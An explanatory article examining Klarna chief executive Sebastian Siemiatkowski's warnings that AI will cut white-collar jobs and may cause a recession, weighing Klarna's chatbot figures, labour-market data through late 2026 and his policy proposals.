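# Sebastian Siemiatkowski on AI and white-collar job loss

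## Siemiatkowski, Klarna and the first warning in February 2024

Sebastian Siemiatkowski is the co-founder and chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Since early 2024 he has warned that artificial intelligence will remove many white-collar jobs, such as those in law, translation, marketing, software and administration. He has also said that these losses could cause a recession, and he thinks politicians are too slow to prepare. Over the same period he has promoted Klarna as a company that needs fewer and fewer people because of AI. He often uses Klarna as evidence, so his argument is hard to judge without knowing about the company.

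### Klarna before the chatbot

Siemiatkowski founded Klarna in Stockholm in 2005 with Niklas Adalberth, as Garfinkle recounted in *Klarna’s CEO embraced AI by telling OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2024). Its best-known product is buy now, pay later, a form of short-term credit that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. One common plan splits the price into four interest-free payments. Klarna is also a regulated bank, issues a card with Visa and runs a shopping app. Renaissance Capital's *E-commerce payment plans provider Klarna Group files for an estimated $1 billion* (2025), citing Klarna's own filing, reports about 93 million active customers and 675,000 merchants in 26 countries at the end of 2024, and $105 billion of purchases made through Klarna that year.

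Online shopping boomed during the Covid restrictions, and in June 2021 investors valued Klarna at $45.6 billion. In February 2022 it was still discussing valuations of up to $60 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Klarna’s Valuation Slashed by $39 Billion Amid Fintech Rout* (2022). In July 2022 it raised $800 million at a valuation of $6.7 billion, 85% below its June 2021 valuation. Fortune (2022), using data from the research firm PitchBook, called this the most dramatic of that year's large "down rounds", in which a company sells new shares at a lower price than before.

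Klarna had already begun to reduce its staff in May 2022, when it announced that it would cut about 700 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce of 7,000. Siemiatkowski blamed the war in Ukraine, inflation, weaker consumer sentiment, a volatile stock market and a likely recession, and did not cite AI as a reason. The BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession* also attributes the cuts to Klarna's operating loss, which had grown fourfold in a year, from 1.62 billion to 6.58 billion Swedish kronor.

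Hogg reported in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (2024) that Klarna's loss shrank by 76% in 2023, to 2.5 billion kronor ($241 million), while revenue rose 22%. According to Garfinkle, Klarna returned to profit in November 2023. The recovery was therefore well under way before the chatbot that made Siemiatkowski famous went live worldwide.

Klarna went public in New York in September 2025. Siemiatkowski was still chief executive in August 2026, when the company lowered its outlook and said its finance and marketing chiefs would leave (Pizzolato, *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook*, 2026).

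### OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig"

Siemiatkowski tried ChatGPT in November 2022, after people on Twitter recommended it, and was "blown away". He tells the story in Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, so the setting was friendly. After Christmas he decided to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before Altman became impossible to reach. He got a meeting because Sequoia had invested in both companies. He flew to San Francisco, pretending to have other business there, and found that his two-hour meeting had been cut to 30 minutes.

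He pitched a European bank as a good testing ground, telling Altman that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", Garfinkle reported. The two companies set up a shared chat channel and began to experiment. Klarna became the first European company to launch a ChatGPT plugin, an add-on for finding products and comparing prices, according to *Klarna*, a customer story on OpenAI's website.

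Klarna's customer-service chatbot, which the company calls its AI assistant, grew out of a project to handle disputes between shoppers and merchants. When a shopper says a parcel never came and the merchant says it shipped, Klarna has to collect the evidence and decide who bears the cost. One team built a tool that found the relevant documents, passed them to OpenAI's model and helped staff decide. The team could demonstrate it within two months. Siemiatkowski says that about two months later the team ran out of cases, though there had always been a backlog. Klarna then tried the same approach on ordinary customer chats.

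Klarna had a rule that customers should always know whether they were talking to a machine. A bug broke the rule in a few thousand conversations, and Siemiatkowski and his colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the answers were good. Much of the remaining work was on the manuals. Siemiatkowski compared the model to an employee who turns up every day having forgotten everything about Klarna, so the manuals had to be complete. He said the better manuals helped the human agents as well. Some of the improvement in service, then, came from clearer documentation, which Klarna could have written without any AI.

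Klarna began a hiring freeze in autumn 2023, before the assistant's launch, with engineers as the main exception. The workforce would shrink because the company would not replace people who left. A spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023 but was now influencing recruitment.

### The announcement of 27 February 2024

Klarna (2024) published the assistant's results in a press release after its first month live worldwide. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. The assistant was available 24 hours a day in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. It handled matters such as refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and wrong invoices, and customers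 could still ask for a person. Klarna's most widely repeated claim was that the assistant was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. The company expected it to add $40 million to profit in 2024.

These were the company's own numbers after four weeks. On the Sequoia podcast, Siemiatkowski put the old average at 14 minutes and explained that human agents usually handle several chats at once, leaving each customer waiting in between. The assistant replies immediately. The drop to 2 minutes is a real gain for the customer, but it mostly reflects shorter waits and is weak evidence of how much labour a chat used to take.

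The $40 million was a forecast. In CBS News' 2024 interview *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski described it as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its customer-service suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them. It equals about 2% of Klarna's revenue of about $2 billion.

Two days after the announcement, *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), published in The Pragmatic Engineer, reported an outside test of the assistant. The newsletter's writer, a software engineer by trade, bought something through Klarna and asked the assistant about the order. It always answered within 20 seconds, switched to fluent Hungarian, made nothing up in 15 minutes of probing, and passed anything complicated to a human. The writer judged it a well-built replacement for first-line support, where agents give the same answers to the same questions all day, and pointed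 out that companies had automated such work for years without language models.

Siemiatkowski said that many of the customers who avoided the assistant typed "Agent" as their first message. He attributed this to a decade of terrible chatbots and expected these customers to change their minds.

### What "700" meant

The figure is a full-time equivalent, which measures work by the number of full-time people needed to do it. It does not count people dismissed. It could not have referred to Klarna's own staff, because Klarna told CBS News that it employed no customer-service agents. The agents worked for contractors, so they were not included in Klarna's headcount, then around 4,000, and a fall in their number would not change it.

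Klarna had been using an average of about 3,000 outsourced agents. A spokesperson said the number would fall to around 2,300, according to Tech.eu's *Power of AI is "happening right now" says Klarna boss*, and the difference is the 700. Siemiatkowski gave CBS News a less precise figure of a little more than 2,000.

The assistant handled two thirds of the chats, but the need for agents fell by less than a quarter. The most likely explanation, based on The Pragmatic Engineer's test, is that the assistant handled the short, routine conversations and people handled the long ones. Klarna did not publish the calculation, and observers later questioned it.

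The number matched the size of Klarna's 2022 layoffs, which immediately raised the question of whether a chatbot had replaced those 700 people. Klarna told the technology site Gizmodo that the assistant was "in no way connected" to the earlier cuts (*Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*). The dates support Klarna, since it announced the layoffs six months before ChatGPT existed. Siemiatkowski also told CBS News that none of the people who left (he put them at around 800) had been customer-service agents.

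Klarna also said that nobody had lost a job because of the assistant. Its head of policy and communications, Filippa Bolz, told Gizmodo that the four or five contractors involved had over 650,000 employees between them and would move the agents to other clients. Siemiatkowski made the same point with a lower figure for the contractors' staff, 200,000, but on the podcast he said only that nobody had lost a job "as far as I know". Klarna knew that it had dismissed no one itself, but only the contractors could say what had happened to the 700 people's worth of work there. Gizmodo noted that the outcome at the contractors remained to be seen.

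### The appeal to politicians

In a post on X about the results, Siemiatkowski wrote that the agents would work for the contractors' other customers in the short term, but that more companies would adopt the same technology in the longer term. Society would then have to consider the people affected, he wrote, even if the change was good for society as a whole. He said he was sharing the statistics so that decision-makers would see that "this is happening right now".

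In the press release, Siemiatkowski made the same shift within a single statement. He began with better prices for customers, more interesting work for employees and "better returns for our investors", and ended by urging society and politicians to consider the effects carefully and calling for "considerate, informed and steady stewardship". He named no law, tax or programme; his proposals came in later interviews. Newsweek received the same statement when it covered the launch.

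The promotion and the warning began on the same day, and both relied on the figure of 700. Investors could see it as a saving. Bolz told Gizmodo that Klarna had chosen to publish it "to indicate the more long-term consequences" of AI. Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that he had expected people to react badly, but thought politicians were too slow and wanted to show them something more than "fun demos on Twitter". Both purposes can be genuine, but the timing was commercially convenient. Hogg noted that Klarna, which declined to comment, was reportedly in talks with banks about an IPO at a valuation of $20 billion.

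### Later statements

Siemiatkowski has returned to the subject many times since. His main statements are these:

- 2024, CBS News: the 700 figure, the hiring freeze and support for people who lose work to AI.
- 2024, Sequoia Capital's podcast: slow politicians, translators in Brussels and what governments might do.
- August 2024, *Financial Times*, as relayed by Fortune (2024): an aim of about 2,000 employees, with no deadline.
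- December 2024, Bloomberg Television, covered by Fortune (2024): an end to hiring, and AI's ability to do all jobs.
- 6 January 2025, a post on X that Fortune reproduced: machine reasoning and his own job.
- May 2025, Bloomberg News: recruiting people for customer service again. Less than a week later, in an interview covered by PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*: a 40% smaller staff, partly through AI.
- June 2025, *The Times Tech Podcast*, covered by Hogg (2025): white-collar job losses as a cause of recession.
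- 13 June 2025, Semafor, in Edgecliffe-Johnson's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* (2025): AI and employment at Klarna and beyond.
- October 2025, Bloomberg Television, the basis of Bloomberg Law's *AI Jobs Shock Is Coming and Firms Aren’t Ready, Klarna CEO Says* (2025): upheaval in knowledge work, and technology executives who play it down.
- November 2025, Klarna's earnings call, summarised in GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025): an update of the 700 figure to 853, and of the saving to $60 million.
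- February 2026, the *20VC* podcast, covered by Munis in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (2026): fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, and agreement with Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about white-collar jobs.

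## Why he expects AI to cut office jobs and cause a recession

Siemiatkowski has made his argument in parts across several interviews. He says AI can already do the work of office staff, and that employers who notice this stop replacing people who leave. He expects office jobs to go first, while jobs that depend on physical work or human contact last longer. He thinks new jobs will come, but too late for the people who lost the old ones, and that enough such losses will cause a recession. The evidence is strongest for the slowdown in hiring and weakest for the recession.

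### What AI can do

In December 2024 he told Bloomberg Television that AI "can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do" and that the only remaining question was how to apply it (Burleigh, 2025, *Klarna's CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job*). After the remark drew attention, he wrote on X on 6 January 2025 that work is "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience" and that the breakthrough in machine reasoning had already happened. He said his work was a large part of who he was, and he called the thought that it might become unnecessary "gloomy" (Lake, 2025, *Klarna CEO says he feels 'gloomy' because AI is developing so quickly*).

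The German gaming site Mein-MMO relayed more of the post in *The CEO of a large company claims*. Siemiatkowski argued that complex reasoning is only a combination of simpler steps, and that machines now perform those steps almost without error. He compared the situation to the year 1700, when people could in theory have built cars or rockets but did not yet know how. This comparison makes his claim that AI can do every job much weaker than it sounded on television. If AI can do every job only in that sense, the claim is little help in predicting when anyone will lose work.

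The step from simple to complex also depends heavily on how many errors the word "almost" allows. If a job takes 50 steps in a row and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete all 50 without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%. Checking and correcting along the way helps, but someone has to do that or build a machine that can.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected in early 2025 that AI handles tasks better than whole jobs. Google's James Manyika made a similar point in a series on AI and jobs by the technology newsletter Platformer, summarised in *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. Klarna's own assistant is a good example, as it took over most of the chats but far less of the agents' work. Siemiatkowski had been more cautious earlier in 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that there was "no chance" human agents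 would disappear soon, and that language models wrote dull advertising copy because their training made them favour average writing.

The objection is somewhat weaker now than it was then. As of late 2026, AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, told Platformer that software engineering as people know it is over, though he expects a new "builder" profession to create more jobs than it destroys.

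A large part of the problem has been applying the technology. *Här slår AI mot jobben* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which 61% of service firms used AI, but at the median service firm only 17% of employees did.

### Shrinking by not hiring

Siemiatkowski said of Klarna in the Bloomberg interview, "By not hiring we're simply shrinking". About 20% of its staff leave each year. At that rate, a company that replaces no one will halve in a little over three years without dismissing anyone.

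Natural attrition works less well for a whole economy than for one company. Many people resign because another employer offers them something better, so if most employers stop hiring, fewer people resign and attrition slows. The US may already be in that position. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, calls it a "low hire, low fire" situation (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Such a market mainly hurts people looking for work, since those with jobs are fairly safe.

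The New York Fed survey supports Siemiatkowski here. Only 4% of service firms had laid off staff because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, but about 15% said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar pattern. Employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had fallen by about 1% since late 2022, and workers under 25 had suffered most because employers were not creating entry-level jobs.

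Edwards found it plausible that firms with more productive workers don't expand their staff, but she thinks the weak labour market matters more. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022, and hiring peaked about three months later. Employers with plenty of applicants could then ask for more experience, which beginners lack. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the timing alone cannot separate the two causes.

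Sweden has a similar puzzle. Colliander reports that TRR, an organisation that helps dismissed white-collar workers find new jobs, analysed about 50,000 cases and saw no sign that AI was behind a growing share of them. New graduates have nevertheless had a much harder time finding work. TRR's data cover people who lost a job, so they would not show the effect Siemiatkowski describes, in which the employer never advertises the job.

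### Offices before trucks and hospitals

Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that knowledge jobs looked easier to replace than truck driving, although everyone had been convinced that self-driving cars would come first. He said capable robots seemed further away. A year later, he told Semafor that a nurse would be harder to replace than a chief executive, Edgecliffe-Johnson reported.

He also expects some work to survive because people want a person to do it. He told Semafor that AI can imitate empathy but people crave human connection, and that speaking to a real agent may become "a VIP thing" that customers pay extra for. In February 2026, according to Munis, he still thought human connection would be vital in the work of Klarna employees who look after retailers such as Nike and Shein.

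This is consistent with the claim that AI can do every job only if customers refuse AI even for work it is able to do. In that case, ability alone does not predict who will lose a job. The exception could be large, because clients care who advises them in much of law, banking and sales, the kinds of office work he expects to shrink.

US employment data slightly support his view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment had fallen by 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI, while it rose by 0.8% in all others. Edwards called the comparison "illustrative, but not definitive" when Platformer asked her about it. She said technology companies that depend on investors' money may be hiring cautiously because they fear higher interest rates.

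Job losses don't neatly follow the order he predicts, either. In November 2026 US health care added 17,000 jobs and construction 8,000, but leisure and hospitality, where the work is both physical and personal, lost 31,000, according to Rainey. Those figures cover only one month, but Procter & Gamble wants to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce, the people who make and ship its goods, by 2030. In *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), the Chinese financial site 中财网 attributes the plan to automation.

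### The Brussels translator

Siemiatkowski accepts that new jobs will appear, but says they won't help displaced workers in the short term. In 2024 he told Sequoia Capital that Brussels employed 10,000 people to translate European legislation, and that tools such as DeepL and ChatGPT had made them almost redundant. He said it would not be easy to tell a 55-year-old translator, "Don't worry, you're going to become a YouTube influencer." He repeated the example on Bloomberg Television in October 2025, saying that new jobs would come, but that in the shorter term "that doesn't help the Brussels translator" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

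Siemiatkowski's figure of 10,000 translators is best read as a rough recollection. He introduced it with "if I remember correctly", and when he repeated the point he said 8,000, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO Says AI Will Drive ‘Massive Shift’ in Employment*. His point would be the same with half as many translators. He also didn't claim that AI would replace all of them. In 2024 he qualified "redundant" with "to some degree", and in 2025 he expected some people to stay on and check quality.

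Edwards is more hopeful about people's prospects after they lose a job. She told Platformer that the average spell of unemployment in the US lasts less than three months and that the vast majority of displaced workers would find something. But that average covers all unemployed people, and Siemiatkowski's example is a specialist near the end of his career, who is likely to find the search harder. Edwards accepts that a small group finds work again only by changing what they look for or gaining new qualifications, and that this group could grow.

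Cheap translation creates work, but often for people other than translators. When eBay introduced automatic translation of its listings, international exports rose by 17.5%, according to research that Fortune cited in an article on call centres. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that labour also becomes easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. An exporter or a call-centre worker in Manila may gain from this, but Siemiatkowski's point is that the translator in Brussels does not.

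### From lost jobs to recession

Siemiatkowski made a hedged forecast of a recession on *The Times Tech Podcast* in June 2025. He said that macroeconomic predictions are "like horoscopes", but his "suspicion" was that AI would affect white-collar jobs, which "usually leads to at least a recession in the short term", and he did not see how to avoid it. He saw no recession at the time, only weaker consumer sentiment. Hogg's *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven job displacement will cause a recession* (2025) quotes him but omits the hedges from its headline.

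Siemiatkowski's evidence was the emails he received from other executives. Almost every day, he said, the head of a technology firm or other large company wrote to him about becoming more efficient and wanted to compare notes. He said the jobs in those emails added up to a "considerable" number, according to City AM's *Klarna boss*. The emails are some evidence of what executives were planning in 2025, but executives who write to Klarna about efficiency are hardly typical, and their plans to save labour may not lead to job losses.

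The word "usually" is also doubtful, because demand often falls first and employers cut staff in response. In May 2022, Siemiatkowski himself gave a likely recession as one of his reasons for cutting Klarna's workforce.

In the quoted remarks, Siemiatkowski also does not explain how the job losses would cause a recession. Thubron, in *Klarna CEO warns AI may cause a recession*, attributed the predicted recession to the large number of workers replaced. The usual economic reasoning is that people who lose their wages spend less, so other businesses sell less and cut jobs too.

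As an invented example, if office workers earn half of all wages and a tenth of them lose their jobs, 5% of all wages disappear before anything offsets the loss. If a third of these people soon find work at similar pay, and unemployment benefits replace half the income of the rest, the lost income shrinks to about 1.7% of all wages. Savings can cover part of that for a while.

Employers can also put the money they save back into the economy by cutting prices, paying the remaining staff more, investing, or passing it on to shareholders. This only partly offsets the lost spending, because shareholders tend to spend less of an extra dollar than someone who has just lost a salary. Central banks can support demand by lowering interest rates, and governments can spend more. Building AI infrastructure creates demand too, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping US manufacturing to grow in November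 2026.

Whether job losses cause a recession depends mostly on how fast they happen. A 5% loss of wages within a year would be a severe shock, but over ten years it is about half a percent a year, which normal wage growth would more than cover. This is a problem for Siemiatkowski's argument, because he recommends that employers cut jobs through natural attrition, which is slow. The more employers do this, the less likely the sudden drop in spending that a recession requires.

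Klarna's credit losses could rise if he is right. He said on the podcast that its customers owe little on average and that the company is not very sensitive to the economy, but that "people have to lose jobs" for credit losses to rise sharply.

He is optimistic about the long run. In February 2026 he said on the *20VC* podcast that AI might lead, after "a lot of turmoil", to a "golden age of humanity" in which machines do more of the work and people enjoy themselves, Munis reported. He credited the idea to Elon Musk, who expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. This differs from the future in which the translator's successors find new jobs. If most people no longer work, they will need another source of income, and the "golden age" depends on who provides it.

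### The labour market by late 2026

Eighteen months after the podcast, the US economy was still growing. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, employment fell by 6,000 that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and it had also fallen in February and July. It grew in the months between, by as much as 214,000 in March. The economy was not in a recession, which is a broad decline that lasts for months.

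The unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Discouraged office workers could explain that decline, but so could retirements or lower immigration. Rainey found that some economists read the same report as "awesomely strong" and others as "shockingly weak". CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

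Announced layoffs in technology and insurance fit a forecast about office work better than the total for all employers does. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 692,510 planned cuts by US employers from January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Hiring plans were up 36%. More than half of the decline in cuts came from the government, where they fell by 92% after a very bad 2025. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than the year before, and insurers had their worst month on record in November. These figures come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

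Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of the year's cuts, or 21%, according to 中财网. That is 160% more than in the same period of 2025, but less than 0.1% of the roughly 170 million US workers. The monthly figures vary widely, from around 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, were now citing AI.

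All these numbers depend on what companies choose to say. Edwards told Platformer that a firm may have overhired during the pandemic, worry about the economy and have hopes for AI, but mention only AI because shareholders like to hear it. The count could also be too low, since it leaves out jobs that employers quietly decided not to fill.

Call centres are the closest match to Klarna's own experience. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment in them was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarters are the only ones since 2009 in which employment was lower than a year earlier. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).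 Both can be true if companies are moving the remaining work to cheaper countries, in which case AI explains only part of the losses in rich ones.

Several economists doubt that a collapse is coming. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no evidence so far that AI is replacing workers, and notes that 34% of the service firms using AI in the New York Fed survey were retraining staff. Edwards expects companies to run with fewer people but calls the idea of a permanently unemployed class "borderline absurd". She argues that the occupations exposed to AI employ too few people for that, and that economies have recovered from slumps in single industries.

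Colliander concludes from the survey that AI has spread widely but not deeply, which he thinks explains the lack of job losses better than the idea that AI has no effect on employment. Adam Schickling, an economist at the fund manager Vanguard, compares the present to the 1980s, when cash machines had automated some tasks but nobody had yet reorganised work around them. If Colliander and Schickling are right, the lack of job losses in 2026 is weak evidence against Siemiatkowski, who never said when the recession would come.

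## What he asks of governments and of other executives

Siemiatkowski wants governments to support people whose work AI takes over, and he wants other executives to be frank about how much work it will replace. He criticized politicians mainly in 2024, when he said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that they were "too slow on considering and thinking proactively" about what AI will do to society. He repeated the point that July in Fortune's *Klarna’s CEO learned valuable leadership lessons on a Toyota factory floor* (2024), saying he expected "severe and big implications for society" within a few years.

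Later headlines made the complaint broader than he did. Bloomberg Law's October 2025 headline included the phrase "Firms Aren't Ready", and the article opens by claiming that the world has not faced up to the consequences of AI. Tech.co's *Klarna CEO Says the World Isn’t “Ready” for AI Job Shock* puts "Ready" in quotation marks. Bloomberg does not quote him as saying that either firms or the world are unready. In its quotations, he says that "society will have to figure out" what to do and criticises other technology executives, but he does not mention governments.

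Others have since made the same complaint about governments. In *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* (2025), the American politician Pete Buttigieg called the political and policy world "dangerously underprepared". InternetUA's *Ринок праці під загрозою* (2026) reports that about 200 economists, researchers and technology executives, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled *We Must Act Now* in July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had objected in 2025 that AI handles tasks better than whole jobs, helped organise the statement and said he worried that we would not be ready. Euro.cz's *Gatesovo upřímné varování* reports that Bill Gates wrote in an essay that new national bodies and international institutions should work out how to protect people from AI.

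### Proof that a caller is human

When Sequoia's interviewer asked Siemiatkowski what policy he would choose if he had a magic wand, he first said he wanted an electronic identification for humans, like a passport, that would work worldwide or at least within each country. He told CBS News that, from what he had heard, the concern was "less about job security and more about general security".

He is referring to fraud by impersonation. A criminal who copies someone's face and voice can ask a relative for money, or a finance department for a transfer, and the person who answers can no longer rely on recognising the caller. Siemiatkowski had seen how good the copies were, because Klarna had made videos of an artificial version of him and was about to send them to more than 1,000 merchants. Fore reports in *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce* that a replica of him delivered his remarks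 on an earnings call in May 2025. Klarna also opened a hotline that answers customers in his conversational style.

He did not describe how the identification would work, but existing schemes show how it could. A bank or public authority checks a person's passport once and ties a secret key to that person's phone. When someone on a call asks for proof, the phone's owner approves the request with a code or fingerprint, and the other person sees a confirmed name. Most Swedish adults already have this kind of identification, called BankID, which the country's banks issue. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. He most wanted an identification that works worldwide, and neither of these does.

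This kind of check proves only that the owner of the phone approved a request. The owner can approve it and then let a bot do the talking, and a criminal can persuade a victim to approve a request without understanding it. The check would make it harder for strangers to pose as a particular person, but it would be much less reliable as proof that the voice on the line is human, which is the purpose he gave CBS News.

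The proposal has one indirect link to jobs. If customers will pay extra to deal with a person, as he expects, they need a way to know when they are dealing with one.

### Support without stopping AI

On jobs, he told Sequoia Capital that he disagreed with both ends of the political spectrum. He hears people on the left say that AI should stop, and he objects that less democratic countries may continue developing it anyway. That objection is a weaker argument against regulating how employers use AI than against halting its development. A government could, for example, leave research alone but require companies to give longer notice before automating a department.

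Siemiatkowski wants society to support people who lose their jobs to AI, because "not everyone will be able to just retrain into something different". He called the claim from people on the right that there are always new jobs "a little bit of a simplification", and gave a translator in Brussels as a counterexample. He hoped that even plans or ideas for support would bring more empathy to the change.

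He did not say who would qualify, how much they would get or who would pay, and these are important omissions. Siemiatkowski expects much of the shrinking to happen because employers stop recruiting. A translator who loses a job to software is fairly easy to identify, but it is impossible to identify the person a bank would have hired if it had kept recruiting.

The cost of support depends on whether it means retraining or a replacement income. If a 55-year-old translator earned €50,000 a year and the state replaced 60% of that until retirement at 65, it would cost €300,000. For the 10,000 translators in his example, the total would be €3 billion. A year of retraining would cost a small fraction of that, but he has said it won't work for everyone.

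His later interviews make it harder to say who would pay. He told Semafor in June 2025 that Europe's higher taxes on rich people hold back new companies, because successful founders finance them, Edgecliffe-Johnson reported. In October he told Bloomberg that AI would end "excess profits" in banking and software. If competition forces those companies to pass their savings on to customers as lower prices, a tax on their profits will raise less, and governments will have to find the money elsewhere, for instance by taxing consumption.

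By February 2026 he had also changed his mind about the speed of AI adoption. He now thought it "will take longer than people think", according to the episode notes for 20VC's *Is SaaS Dead*. Slower adoption would give politicians more time, and it makes their slowness in 2024 seem less harmful.

### What Sweden and the EU already offer

In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Siemiatkowski's home country, Sweden, passed a law on transition study support for mid-career workers. The support pays people aged 27 to 62 who have worked for a long time to study so that they become more employable. Luleå University of Technology describes it as a grant of up to 80% of a person's salary.

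People can use the study support before they lose a job. According to Omställningsfonden's *Vad skiljer CSNs omställningsstudiestöd från ordinarie studiemedel*, recipients may work part-time while studying, with no limit on their earnings, but the support covers only the hours they take off to study. They can also borrow on top of the grant until the age of 60.

A translator of 55 is young enough for both the grant and the loan, and the translator's years in Brussels would probably count toward eligibility. The agency that runs the scheme looks at work over the previous 14 years and over the previous 24 months. Svensk författningssamling (2022), the official collection of Swedish laws, treats work elsewhere in the European Economic Area as work in Sweden. The scheme could therefore help a Swedish translator who went home, but it is little use to a colleague who translates into Greek or Polish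 and has no tie to Sweden.

The budget is also small next to the shift he predicts. In its *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029* (2026), CSN asked for 2.42 billion kronor for 2027. If a year of full-time study cost the state 250,000 kronor per person, that would pay for just under 10,000 people, about the number of translators in his example.

The EU's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps displaced workers by contributing to the cost of training, job-search advice and starting a business, and since 2021 it has covered jobs lost to automation. A member state can normally apply once at least 200 people have lost their jobs at one company within four months, or within six months across small firms in the same industry and region. That threshold suits a factory closure, but translators who leave one at a time and aren't replaced would probably never reach it, and neither would a company that shrinks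 the way Klarna does.

These schemes partly support his criticism that politicians were slow to think ahead about AI, though they also show that European governments have done something, which he didn't deny. Both schemes are built mainly around retraining, so they do least for those who can't retrain, the people he worries about most. Sweden's age limit and work requirement also exclude most new graduates, who suffer when employers stop hiring beginners.

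### "Oh my God, the jobs are gone"

Siemiatkowski has been harsher about other executives than about politicians. Hogg reported that in June 2025 he said many people in technology, particularly chief executives, "tend to downplay the consequences of AI on jobs", and that he didn't want to be one of them. The same week he told Semafor that some Silicon Valley chief executives reassure audiences that new jobs will replace the old ones, but tell him in private, "Oh my God, the jobs are gone". He called this "dishonest". By October he had softened his tone and told Bloomberg that his "tech bros" were "slightly, you know, not to the point".

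He named none of the executives, so nobody can check the private conversations. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because an executive can believe that jobs at one company are gone and that others will appear elsewhere, which is roughly Siemiatkowski's own view. Saying both becomes dishonest when executives let their own employees think they are safe.

He checks what executives say in public by looking up their companies' headcounts on LinkedIn to see how serious they are about automating work. Headcount is a crude measure, because companies also shrink when sales fall or when they have hired too many people. It also leaves out contractors, so it would have missed the work behind Klarna's own figure of 700.

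Executives have reasons to play down job losses. After a backlash on social media against Duolingo's "AI-first" plans, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, had to assure users that the language-learning company would still hire people. But shareholders like to hear about AI, as Edwards pointed out, so an executive may tell customers and staff that little will change while telling investors that a great deal will.

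He asks other executives to be candid with their own staff. He told Semafor that managers keep quiet because they think they are protecting people, and that this leads to "bad outcomes and lack of trust". He would rather trust employees "to be grown-ups". Early warning helps someone who can use it to retrain or look for other work. But it costs the employer very little, and in these interviews he didn't ask companies that save money with AI to pay for the support he wants from society.

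### Amodei and the optimists

Other executives have given this warning too. Fore mentions Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that he was "more in Dario's camp" and expected "a very big shift", according to Munis. He agreed with Amodei about the size of the change and the need to be honest about it, but he gave no unemployment figure.

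Amodei has been more specific about money as well. In an interview with Axios in May 2025 he suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of their models, for it to redistribute. That at least makes clear who would pay. The tax would raise a modest amount at first. On revenue of $100 billion it would bring in $3 billion, or less than $20 for each US worker. The amount would grow with the use of AI, so the tax would raise the most if the two men are right about how much work AI takes over.

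Amodei's forecast is also about a different group, beginners who need a first job, whereas Siemiatkowski's usual example is a specialist near the end of a career who needs an income or a new occupation. A government that took both warnings seriously would therefore need at least two programmes.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang expects AI to change everyone's job and make some obsolete, but argues that companies hire more people when they become more productive, because they have more ideas to pursue. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an interest in people staying calm about AI. Some economists without that interest are also fairly hopeful. David Autor of MIT expects AI mostly to augment workers, PYMNTS reported, and points to 200 years of automation. Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion thinks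 AI will eliminate jobs but need not cause mass unemployment, according to Engeseth (2026), in *Nobelpristagaren*.

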